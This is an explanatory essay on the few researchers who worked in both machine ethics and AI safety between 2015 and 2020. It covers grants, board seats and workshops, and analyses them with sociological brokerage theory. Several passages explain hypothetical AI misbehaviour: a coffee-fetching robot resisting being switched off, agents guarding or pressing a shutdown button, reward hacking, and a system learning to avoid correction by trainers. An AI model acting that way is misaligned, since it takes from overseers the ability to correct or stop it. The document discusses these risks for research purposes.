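# Researchers who worked in both machine ethics and AI safety, 2015–2020

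## Machine ethics, AI safety and the idea of a broker

Machine ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave. Machine ethics is research on enabling machines to take moral considerations into account when they make decisions. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control. In 2015 the two fields had different founding texts and mostly different people, though they can look like one subject from outside. Only a handful of researchers held posts or published in both between 2015 and 2020. Sociologists use the term "broker" for a person who connects two groups that otherwise have little contact. The questions of interest about these few brokers are what they brought from one field to the other, whether anyone there used it, and why so few others did the same.

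### Machine ethics around 2015

The standard overview of machine ethics was *Moral Machines* (2008), by Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and the philosopher Colin Allen. In a Carnegie Council podcast, *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach recalled that they had asked whether engineers could make AI systems sensitive to moral considerations, and whether the systems could then factor those considerations into their choices.

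Nearly everyone who hears that question thinks first of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and Wallach uses them to show why the question is hard. In order of priority, the laws tell a robot to do no harm to humans, to obey them, and to preserve itself. A robot on a battlefield might see a surgeon, knife in hand, bending over a wounded soldier. The first law requires the robot to protect the soldier, but the robot may lack the understanding to tell whether the surgeon is there to help or to kill, and so be unable to apply even a clear rule.

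Wallach and Allen sorted machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral matters. A machine with operational morality has little of either. Its engineers decide beforehand what it should do, so its conduct reflects their values or their employer's. Functional morality begins where designers can no longer foresee every situation, and the machine needs its own procedure for recognising moral problems and choosing acceptably. Wallach's example is a self-driving car. Human beings, who have full moral agency, are at the far end of the scale. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik point out that the middle category is convenient because it lets researchers build something without first settling whether a machine can be a moral agent. They also count the vision systems of current self-driving cars as functionally moral, which seems generous, since a program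 can steer around a pedestrian without registering that anything moral is at stake.

Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit had already set out the possible methods in a 2005 paper. In a top-down design, the programmer encodes moral rules before the machine starts work. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from its environment which features of a situation matter morally and which decisions deserve praise. Researchers have tried this with evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Because no set of rules covers every case, and the designer of a bottom-up system does not control what it ends up learning, Allen, Wallach and Smit proposed hybrids of the two. The problem with bottom-up learning resembles what AI safety researchers call reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended.

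Machine ethics drew people from philosophy, logic and robotics. A 2006 issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* included papers by Thomas Powers on the prospects for a Kantian machine, Christopher Grau on robots and utilitarianism, and James Moor on the importance and difficulty of machine ethics. Logicians worked on writing moral norms in formal languages, and computer scientists worked on verifying that a program obeys them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, edited the collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), which grew out of an autumn 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, according to an encyclopedia article also titled *Machine ethics*. The bibliography of *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion with the Andersons, includes their work on prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier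 duty overrides them. The Andersons used machine learning to extract such duties, and principles for deciding between them, from a dialogue about dilemmas.

### AI safety, and a third community

In this period, "AI safety" referred to the work of two research communities. Francis Rhys Ward, then about to begin a doctorate at Imperial College London, distinguished them in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). One came from safety engineering and had long experience of assuring autonomous systems, such as assistive flight technology, by setting safety requirements and gathering evidence that a system meets them. The other was newer and focused on AI that might become more capable than people. The brokers belonged to the newer community, and "AI safety" refers to its work from here on.

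In Ward's account, the central question of AI safety is how to get machines to want what their makers want. AI researchers commonly model a system as an agent that maximises the expected value of some objective. Nobody can write down everything people care about as an objective, so the agent will pursue an incomplete one and will have reasons to resist interference. Ward borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has an incentive to stop anyone who tries. The robot need not be malicious or conscious, but it must be capable enough to foresee being switched off and do something about it, which is why researchers in the field worried about highly capable future systems.

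In 2015 much of this work took place in a few small institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, worked on mathematical problems about the goals and reasoning of powerful agents. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI speaker says the institute decided at the beginning of 2013 to move from strategy research to technical research. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI. The Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014, funded research and brought people together. Ward's list for 2020 adds groups at DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, the last two of which did not exist at the start of 2015.

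Safety researchers increasingly described their problem as value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals or behaviour fit what people want or value. This is close to machine ethics, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik compared the two fields because people had begun to use their names interchangeably. They find that machine ethicists hope centuries of moral philosophy can help a machine strive towards the good, while much alignment research starts from the fear that it will do harm. Machine ethicists also draw on moral theories such as Kant's or the utilitarians', whereas alignment researchers who use philosophy at all tend to prefer political philosophy and its ways of reaching agreement among people with different values. The comparison dates from 2025 and fits 2015 only roughly, because alignment researchers mostly turned to political philosophy later.

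A third community, AI ethics, studies the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems already in use, while machine ethics studies how a machine might reason about right and wrong. Over the following years, "ethics" in discussions of AI came to mean AI ethics almost exclusively. When Wallach told the history of machine ethics in 2021, the Carnegie Council published it under the heading of AI ethics, and he began with inequality in the digital economy.

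This change of meaning makes the earlier period easy to misread. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced models for at least six months. Critics replied that it drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), describe the resulting tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety", and argue that the two camps overlap and hold more varied views than the quarrel suggests. In that quarrel, "ethics" means the study of AI's social effects. The field that Wallach and Allen mapped had an earlier disagreement with AI safety over a different subject.

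### Yampolskiy's rejection

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also spent time as a visiting fellow at MIRI, stated that disagreement most bluntly. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, gave his chapter the subtitle "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". (The chapter has a copyright line of 2013, but the one that follows it in the same book, Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), has one of 2012, so either year may turn up in citations.)

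He begins by complaining that most papers in machine ethics are purely philosophical, repeating that the field is needed and disputing whether the machine should be Kantian, utilitarian or something else. He argues that because ethical norms are not universal, nobody could pick one code that would satisfy humanity as a whole. He also objects to building a machine that could pass a "Moral Turing Test" by matching a human's moral performance. Humans sometimes act immorally, so the machine would too, and he thinks people should not accept that from something they design.

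Both points reflect a concern about power, which he put more plainly in an interview that MIRI published. He thinks machine ethicists want to build an artificial ethicist that passes moral judgment on people, perhaps even on who lives and who dies. He argues that people cannot take back that authority once they hand it over, and that they have no way to reward or punish a machine for a wrong decision, so they end up with "an immortal dictator with perfect immunity against any prosecution". In his example, a fully autonomous military drone has to judge which humans are enemies worth killing, while a drone that only locates possible targets and waits for a person to decide makes no such judgment.

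He proposed replacing machine ethics with safety engineering, which treats an AI system as a product that either meets its formal specification or does not. His grand challenge for the new field was to build a system that can redesign itself over thousands of generations and produce, at each one, a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check. On values, he drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to offer cares mainly whether the inhabitants obey the law and respect property, and much less whether they share the retiree's values.

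Yampolskiy's chapter makes a milder claim than its subtitle suggests. He asks that scientific work "supplement" the philosophical discussion, and he wants the experts who vet a confined AI to know the latest developments in machine ethics. I think his argument from disagreement also applies to laws. People disagree about laws as well as morals, so somebody still has to choose the laws that a law-abiding machine will obey.

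Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI and conducted the interview, raised a different objection. He regarded the two approaches as complementary. He said engineering constraints might be enough for the limited systems of the day but would fail for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence, which would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering works only on machines that are not fully autonomous. He thought fully autonomous machines could never be safe, because human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and because no one could verify that a self-modifying intelligence greater than ours still held to them. He believed such machines should not exist, although he did not expect to persuade the world. The two men therefore disagreed about whether anyone could give a powerful machine good values, and on that question Muehlhauser was closer to the machine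 ethicists than to Yampolskiy.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used the machine ethicists' own term, looking for "a machine ethics suitable for navigating an intelligence explosion", a rapid process in which an AI system keeps improving itself. They recommended ideal preference theories, which hold, roughly, that what is valuable is what people would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. At this point, researchers at MIRI, at least, could move freely between AI safety and machine ethics.

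### What a broker does

The sociologist Ronald Burt gave the best-known account of how people might benefit from crossing such a border. In *Structural Holes* (1992), he argued that a person can gain an advantage by bridging a structural hole, a gap between groups that have few ties to each other. Zádor, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure*, summarise the advantages he later listed. Brokers get more varied information, which helps them to be creative; they get it earlier than others; and they control what passes between the groups. A researcher who attends the seminars of two fields may hear of a useful method before their colleagues do, and can choose whether to share it. The position is hard to keep because bridging ties decay, as Burt found. *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) calls brokerage "a fragile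 relationship".

Burt's broker is an individual seeking advantage. In 1989, Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez looked instead at how a broker connects groups. In their model, something such as a paper, a request or an introduction passes from person A through the broker, B, to person C. B's role depends only on which of the three belong to the same group, and there are five possible combinations.

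| Role | Group membership | Example from research life |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A, B and C all belong to one group | A logician passes one logician's draft to another |
| Gatekeeper | B and C belong to one group, A to another | A clinician who also does research picks out the new studies worth sending to clinical colleagues |
| Representative | A and B belong to one group, C to another | The same clinician tells university scientists that a planned study would not work in a practice |
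| Consultant | A and C belong to one group, B to another | An economist introduces two philosophers who have never met |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | A grant officer puts a philosopher in touch with a programmer |

The two examples with a clinician follow *Clinician-Scientists in-and-between Research and Practice* (de Groot, Baggen and colleagues, 2020), a study based on interviews with 17 Dutch doctors who had a second career in research. Gould and Fernandez assume that each person belongs to exactly one group, which is not true of someone with posts in two fields, so de Groot and colleagues asked the doctors how they saw themselves. All 17 acted as representatives. Those who saw themselves mainly as researchers typically acted as gatekeepers too, while those who combined both identities acted mostly as liaisons and moved between roles more freely. The study uses "liaison"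 in a looser sense than the strict definition, also given in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Brokerage*, under which a liaison belongs to neither group. These doctors belonged to both. The looser sense is a better fit for people with posts in both machine ethics and AI safety.

Group size affects how often a person can play each of these roles. Zádor and colleagues imagine one group of three people and another of ten. A member of the small group can act as a representative at most 20 times, by linking each of 2 colleagues to each of 10 outsiders, but as a coordinator only twice, once in each direction between those 2 colleagues. A member of the large group can act as a representative at most 27 times and as a coordinator at most 72 times. Someone in a small field therefore has far more chances to link colleagues to outsiders than to link colleagues to each other, whatever their inclinations.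 To correct for this, Zádor and colleagues divide the number of times a person plays a role by the number of times that person could have played it.

Brokers can also arise by chance. Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle warn in their LibreTexts chapter that if any connected population is divided into groups, even at random, some members will lie between them. In their example network of ten organizations, the two busiest brokers did not differ greatly from what random ties would produce. Similarly, a researcher's affiliation with both fields is weak evidence that they connected the two. Better evidence is uptake, meaning one field's use of the other's work, which can be traced through citations, joint papers, funding and borrowed methods.

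## Who held positions in both fields

People can be counted as belonging to both machine ethics and AI safety if they held a formal post or led a funded project in each at some time between 2015 and 2020. This is a better test than whether they signed an open letter, which takes a minute and is poor evidence that someone works in a field. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*, they included six past presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers.

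Holding office in AAAI counts as a position in neither field under this test, because the society covers all of AI research. An AAAI president can bring safety research to the attention of AI researchers in general, but few of them work on machine ethics.

Grants are harder to classify. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute announced 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. A few were machine ethics projects, so their lead researchers did machine ethics with AI safety money. The grant alone qualifies them under a loose reading of the test, but a strict reading requires another tie.

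### Francesca Rossi and the boards

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, held positions in both fields by either definition. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that she had joined the institute's scientific advisory board. She was then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and AAAI's list of past officers shows that she served on its executive council until 2016. By January 2017 she was on leave from Padova, working at an IBM research centre, and co-chaired AAAI's committee on AI and ethics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), a booklet of conference biographies. By about 2020 she also represented IBM on the board of the Partnership on AI, which includes technology companies and groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

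Few of Rossi's positions had much to do with machine ethics in the strict sense. Her later job at IBM was global leader for AI ethics, which is a separate field, and the AAAI committee probably belongs to that field too. She counts as a machine ethicist because of the project that won her one of the 2015 grants. Her team planned to write basic ethical "laws" as constraints on a machine's actions, give them priorities that could depend on context, and add a procedure for resolving conflicts. The machines would also learn ethical principles. In the terms Allen, Wallach and Smit had used ten years earlier, this was a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design. Rossi applied it to groups in which people and machines make decisions together.

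Her tie to AI safety is her seat on the advisory board. That gives her two ties, both through the same institute. The seat may not have involved much work, as the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman were also on the board.

Apart from Rossi, hardly any of the brokers was both an AAAI leader and a member of a Future of Life Institute board. The institute's *Our people* lists Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Victoria Krakovna as its governing board, and none of them appears among AAAI's past officers. The scientific advisory board had 14 members. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* names nine of them, and the only computer scientists among the nine are Rossi and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's term on AAAI's council ended in 2000. Two of the named members therefore qualify if any AAAI office at any date counts, but only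 Rossi does if the person had to hold the office while on the board. If "leader" means president, none of them qualified before 2022, when Rossi began her term.

AAAI's presidents had looser ties to the institute. Six people led the society between 2012 and 2025, and four of them (Manuela Veloso, Thomas Dietterich, Bart Selman and Rossi) led projects that won 2015 grants. A fifth, Subbarao Kambhampati, attended the institute's January 2017 conference while he was president. The institute was therefore well connected to the people who ran AI research, but most of these ties do not show whether it was well connected to machine ethics.

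### The other candidates

Wendell Wallach, the co-author of *Moral Machines*, meets the strict test more clearly than Rossi does because his ties to the two fields came from different organizations. He chaired Technology and Ethics studies at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and he won a $180,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for workshops with The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that he advised. He argued in his proposal, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, that scholars working on safe and controllable AI were often unaware of work in complementary fields and so repeated it. This gap is close to what Burt describes as a structural hole, and Wallach was asking for money to bridge it. He was also unusual in calling the field "machine ethics." The 2017 booklet has biographies of well over a hundred people, and the phrase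 occurs only once, in his.

Vincent Conitzer, a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke University, counts as having held positions in both fields only on the loose reading. His project, "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence", was clearly machine ethics. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, describes how the team collected people's moral decisions and used machine learning to look for a general pattern in them. The institute recommended $200,000 for the work. His biography from the period lists no post at a safety organisation, so the grant has to count as his tie to both fields.

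On a loose reading, the people who worked in both fields include some who are rarely mentioned as brokers between them. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, won a grant to give planning programs a set of social norms that they would not knowingly violate. He objected that planning programs could not tell good side effects from bad ones. Kaj Sotala won a grant to study whether deep learning could acquire "moral concepts", the concepts through which people define their values. Adrian Weller of Cambridge is an arguable case. He proposed AI agents that would police other AI agents, perhaps by setting traps for them, and he began from the premise that people are unsure which moral system is best even for themselves. This list depends a good deal on which projects one funder chose in one year.

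Russell had stronger ties to AI safety than the other researchers in this section. He directed the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, sat on the Future of Life Institute's advisory board, and in 2014 was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge (2014). His 2015 grant was for systems that learn what people want by observing them. He wrote in his summary that this is difficult because people have limits. For example, a machine should not conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they do not care about curing it.

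Russell's work on learning human preferences counts as machine ethics only under a broad definition of the field. Learning what someone wants does not tell a system whether that person ought to have it, and a machine ethicist would want the system to consider both questions. On that view, Russell has no tie to machine ethics. But under the ideal preference theories that Muehlhauser and Helm recommended, learning preferences and correcting for human limits is a route to moral knowledge, so his work qualifies. The table below follows the narrower view because the broader one would count nearly all research on value alignment as machine ethics, leaving no boundary between the two fields.

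Bart Selman, of Cornell University, won a grant to study whether machines could go far beyond human intelligence and how fast, a central question in AI safety. He proposed to estimate this using computational complexity theory, which measures how the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The project does not concern moral decisions.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In January 2017 he was academic director of both that centre and the newer Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Being a philosopher does not by itself make him a machine ethicist, and he had previously directed the University of Sydney's Centre for Time. He matters here because the Leverhulme Centre gave a second affiliation to people such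 as Weller, who was an executive fellow there. Rossi also had an affiliation there, but later biographies disagree on what it was. The World Economic Forum calls her a deputy director, while CERN's *Rossi, Francesca* lists her on the advisory board.

Toby Walsh and Benjamin Kuipers, both computer scientists, fail the test. Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, led a research group on algorithmic decision theory and campaigned at the United Nations for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He attended the 2017 conference, but the biography he supplied for it lists no position in either field. Kuipers left AAAI's council in 1995, and neither the 2017 booklet nor the list of 2015 project leaders includes him. Both could still have been brokers through their writing, which this test does not cover.

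Dietterich and Veloso were AAAI presidents with grants from an AI safety programme. Their projects were about robustness and explanation, which are reasonable things to want from a safe machine, but a machine could have both without being able to take moral considerations into account. Dietterich, of Oregon State University, wanted AI systems to cope with "unknown unknowns", situations that their designers had not anticipated. A standard system chooses the action with the highest expected value. His would first rule out actions that might lead to unsafe outcomes, maximise value only among the rest, and ask people for help when it met something unexpected. Veloso, of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted mobile robots to explain their choices to the people around them, who could then correct them.

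| Person | Offices in AI generally | Tie to machine ethics, 2015–2020 | Tie to AI safety, 2015–2020 | Broker role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi | IJCAI president in 2015; AAAI councillor to 2016; AAAI president 2022–2025 | 2015 grant for machines that follow ethical principles | Future of Life Institute advisory board from January 2015 | Liaison, in the looser sense |
| Wendell Wallach | None recorded | Chair of Technology and Ethics studies at Yale's bioethics centre (in 2017) | 2015 grant for workshops | Representative of machine ethics; liaison between other fields |
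| Vincent Conitzer | AAAI councillor to 2017 | 2015 grant for AI that makes moral judgments | The same grant | Representative of machine ethics |
| Daniel Weld | AAAI councillor to 1997 | 2015 grant for agents that respect social norms | The same grant | Representative of machine ethics |
| Kaj Sotala | None recorded | 2015 grant on learning moral concepts | The same grant | Unclear |
| Stuart Russell | AAAI councillor to 2000 | None, unless learning preferences counts | Director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (in 2017); Future of Life Institute advisory board; 2015 grant | Representative of AI safety to AI research |
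| Huw Price | None recorded | None recorded | Academic director of two Cambridge centres (in 2017) | Gatekeeper for AI safety |
| Bart Selman | AAAI councillor to 2002; AAAI president 2020–2022 | None recorded | 2015 grant on the feasibility of superhuman AI | Representative of AI research to AI safety |
| Thomas Dietterich | AAAI president 2014–2016 | None recorded | 2015 grant on unforeseen situations | Representative of AI research to AI safety |
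| Manuela Veloso | AAAI president 2012–2014 | None recorded | 2015 grant on robots that explain themselves | Representative of AI research to AI safety |
| Toby Walsh | AAAI councillor to 2013 | None recorded | None recorded | None under this test |
| Benjamin Kuipers | AAAI councillor to 1995 | None recorded | None recorded | None under this test |

Two people pass the strict test, Rossi and Wallach. Conitzer, Weld and Sotala join them on the loose reading, and Weller would make six.

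The last column uses Gould and Fernandez's roles, but with three groups: machine ethics, AI safety, and the rest of AI research. Conitzer is a representative because his team did machine ethics and reported its results to a safety funder. Price is a gatekeeper because he directed a research centre, and a director has a say in which outsiders' work the members hear about. Rossi belonged to both fields, like the doctors whom de Groot and colleagues called liaisons. The column lists the role each person's position allowed, whether or not they played it.

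Most of the well-known researchers connected AI safety with AI research in general. Dietterich and Veloso did so on American public radio, where they discussed the grant programme with Tegmark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). This was valuable to a young field that many AI researchers did not take seriously, but it was different from carrying ideas between safety researchers and machine ethicists. The classification depends on how the fields are defined, and someone who regards machine ethics as simply a part of AI research would put Dietterich and Conitzer in the same category.

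### What they believed about advanced AI

Several people with ties to AI safety did not share the field's main worry, that highly capable machines might escape human control.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) made the most detailed case against one version of the technological singularity. He defined it as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thought this improbable. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but suspected that people would have to do much of the programming themselves.

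Walsh argued that although computers are much faster than brains, speed alone does not make them intelligent. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also saw no reason why the human level should be a tipping point, since human intelligence is one region on a spectrum that runs from the cockroach upwards. Defenders of the singularity answer that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh replied that these defenders assume what they need to prove, that people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process.

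One of the arguments he considered strongest distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. Human researchers had done that, with difficulty. The argument is convincing for speech recognition but less so for a system whose task is AI research, because such a system would improve learning algorithms by doing its job well.

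Walsh also argued that if returns diminish, even endless self-improvement may not produce unlimited growth in intelligence. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and its first redesign adds 1/2. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never passes 2. The arithmetic supports his point, but the ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain were nine-tenths of the previous one, the total would approach 6, and if the gains did not shrink, there would be no ceiling. His remaining arguments were that intelligence may have natural limits, as the speed of light limits motion, and that even exponentially faster computers cannot solve problems whose difficulty grows faster still.

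Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who had called machine ethics a wrong approach, answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He reports reaching similar conclusions to Walsh's, but gives more weight to the chance that the singularity will happen. Neither man claimed to be certain.

Conitzer was similarly unworried about the near future. In a profile that draws on Conitzer's interview with the website Futurism, Kumar reports his view that AI wiping out humanity was not a viable threat then and would not be for a long while. Conitzer thought that AI as flexible as a person was "still quite far away", but that for a computer scientist this could mean "just on the order of decades", so it made sense to think about it somewhat in advance. He was interested in decisions that existing systems already faced or soon would, such as whether a self-driving car should hit the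 car in front or swerve towards pedestrians.

Conitzer worried that a moral AI that faithfully predicted present-day judgments could fix them in place. A machine that had learned its morals from people a hundred years ago would have learned their racism and sexism, and people a hundred years from now may be as appalled by how we treat animals as we are by those attitudes. Safety researchers have a similar concern, that a powerful system will pursue the wrong objective, but Conitzer reached his through the history of morals and did not need to assume superhuman intelligence.

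In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell* page, Russell instead reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that people will eventually build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they will then have to retain power "forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves. Selman's grant proposal described a general consensus among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, a shorter timeline than Walsh or Conitzer gave. Walsh, who put superhuman AI at 30 or 40 years away, said that many of his colleagues agreed with him. The forecasts concern different milestones, so both could be right, but it is hard to see much of a consensus in them.

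The people with ties to machine ethics mostly had more immediate concerns than Russell. Rossi's proposal mentions self-driving cars, companion robots and medical diagnosis, and she argues that people would trust machines more if the machines behaved as ethically as other humans. Weld complained about existing planning programs. The 2015 programme was broad enough to support them alongside Russell. It also funded projects on tax policy, legal liability and financial markets, and accepting its money did not commit anyone to a view about superintelligence.

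### Who the test leaves out

Judging people by the positions they held favours those with long careers. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's biographies for its January 2015 conference, describes Paul Christiano as a doctoral student who blogs about AI and philanthropy. Two years later he was about to start as a researcher at OpenAI. Other junior researchers at the 2017 conference were just starting AI safety jobs at DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford. Some may have read a good deal of machine ethics and used it in their work, but a list of positions would not show this.

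Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, also meets the test under a generous reading, though he is easy to miss. His 2017 biography lists "AI safety & ethics" as one research interest, and he had a 2015 grant to study how teaching should shape a young AI system's understanding and ethics. His method let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supported, while researchers put it under pressure to see whether it still respected its constraints.

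It also misses people from the ethics side who attended safety meetings, where they could have shared ideas informally, but didn't take a post or lead a project. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgment, attended the 2015 and 2017 conferences. Grégory Bonnet, of the University of Caen Normandy, attended in 2017 and listed moral reasoning and computational ethics among his research topics.

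People who worked mainly through blogs and online forums are the hardest to classify. Much early discussion of AI safety took place there, sometimes under pseudonyms, and a person could influence it for years without a job in the field. The 2017 booklet describes Scott Siskind as a psychiatrist in Michigan who is interested in rationality and existential risk and writes a blog. He held no position in either field and attended only because he was invited as a blogger.

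The dates are also incomplete. AAAI publishes the years its officers' terms ended, but a conference biography shows only that someone held a post when they wrote it. Many of the safety ties come from one institute's grants and guest lists, so the table could be missing machine ethicists who worked with a different safety organisation or had other funding.

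## Workshops and conferences the brokers ran

Whoever organizes a workshop decides which papers get in, who speaks after whom and who sits on the panel. That is more control over what passes between two fields than a seat on an advisory board gives. From 2015, machine ethicists and AI safety researchers met at a series of workshops attached to the large AI conferences, and from 2018 at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. (Wallach's workshops with The Hastings Center were a separate series.)

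Toby Walsh probably had the most say over these meetings, although he held no position in either field. He edited the proceedings of the first workshop, co-edited those of the second, chaired the third, and co-edited the conference proceedings in 2020. Benjamin Kuipers, who also held no position in either field, co-edited the second workshop's proceedings and helped organize the third workshop. A test based on positions therefore misses two of the people who ran the meetings between the two fields.

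### Austin, 2015

The first workshop took place on 25 January 2015 at AAAI's annual conference in Austin, Texas. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 papers from it (*AAAI Workshop*, 2015), including two on how to make a machine's behaviour dependable, one from machine ethics and one from AI safety.

The safety paper was "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, an AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. The four looked for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would make an agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button and pass the same behaviour on to any new subsystems it builds. The agent also should not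 try to prevent or cause the press. This condition is hard to meet because the agent has a reason to guard the button if shutting down scores too low, and a reason to press it if shutting down scores too high. None of the proposals they examined met every condition.

In the machine ethics paper, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield put morality in a separate layer of the robot's program. A team member presented the design at the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. The robot first works out its options, and the ethical layer then filters out the unacceptable ones. In an earlier experiment of Winfield's, a robot could choose to collide with a person who was about to fall into a hole. The person fell in under every other option, so the filter left only the collision. The Liverpool group added a simple way for programmers to state ethical priorities.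 They then used model checking, which examines every possible state of a program, to prove that the filter chose as the programmer had intended.

The talk started a long discussion about whether a separate layer could work in more complex situations. Many people at the workshop preferred a system that mixes moral reasoning with other reasoning by giving every choice a single score and taking the highest. The presenter saw advantages in this but also a risk, for which they cited "Corrigibility". During training, such a system might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it take a lower-scoring choice. This is a small example, from one participant's account, of a machine ethicist using a safety paper from the same workshop to evaluate a design for an ethical machine.

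The audience also liked the idea that a machine should behave ethically and that people should be able to know that it does. Two years earlier, Yampolskiy had demanded proofs of safety as part of the safety engineering he proposed in place of machine ethics. Machine ethicists produced the Liverpool proof, though it was much more modest than the one he wanted because it covered a filter rather than a machine that rewrites itself.

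### Phoenix, 2016

The second workshop was held on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona. AAAI published the proceedings as *AI, Ethics, and Society*, while the Future of Life Institute also called it the "AI, Ethics, and Safety Workshop". The tentative schedule in the institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) has two morning blocks headed "AI and Ethics" and three afternoon blocks headed "AI & Safety", but these headings don't reliably describe what the blocks contained.

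Kuipers opened the first ethics block with a talk on human-like morality for robots. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath followed with one on "patiency", the status of a being to whom others owe moral duties. Jessica Taylor of MIRI then presented quantilizers. An ordinary maximizer takes the action with the highest expected score, which is dangerous if the score omits something people care about, because that action may exploit the omission. A quantilizer starts from a range of mostly harmless actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score and picks at random from, say, the best 10 percent. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original range, which limits the average harm. The method makes a machine safer without giving it any grasp of morality, so Taylor's talk was purely about safety, although it was part of the ethics block.

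The posters were just as mixed. Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had one on convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal. The coffee-fetching robot, for example, has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. Kaj Sotala had a poster on defining human values for machines that learn them, and Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had one on using stories to teach human values to artificial agents.

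Only one of the four talks in the second ethics block, held in the morning, was about machine ethics. In it, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. Yampolskiy spoke just before them on the pathways to dangerous AI, and Miles Brundage spoke on modelling progress in AI. Walsh's talk was about how powerful machines would become, and he argued against the singularity. Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, thought it was perhaps the most contested talk of the workshop.

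Most of the afternoon went to projects funded by the institute's 2015 grants. Max Tegmark and Richard Mallah introduced the programme, and then Sotala, Vincent Conitzer, Fuxin Li, Francesca Rossi and Bas Steunebrink spoke, all within an hour. Conitzer's and Rossi's projects were both machine ethics, but they were classed as safety, presumably because a safety funder had paid for them.

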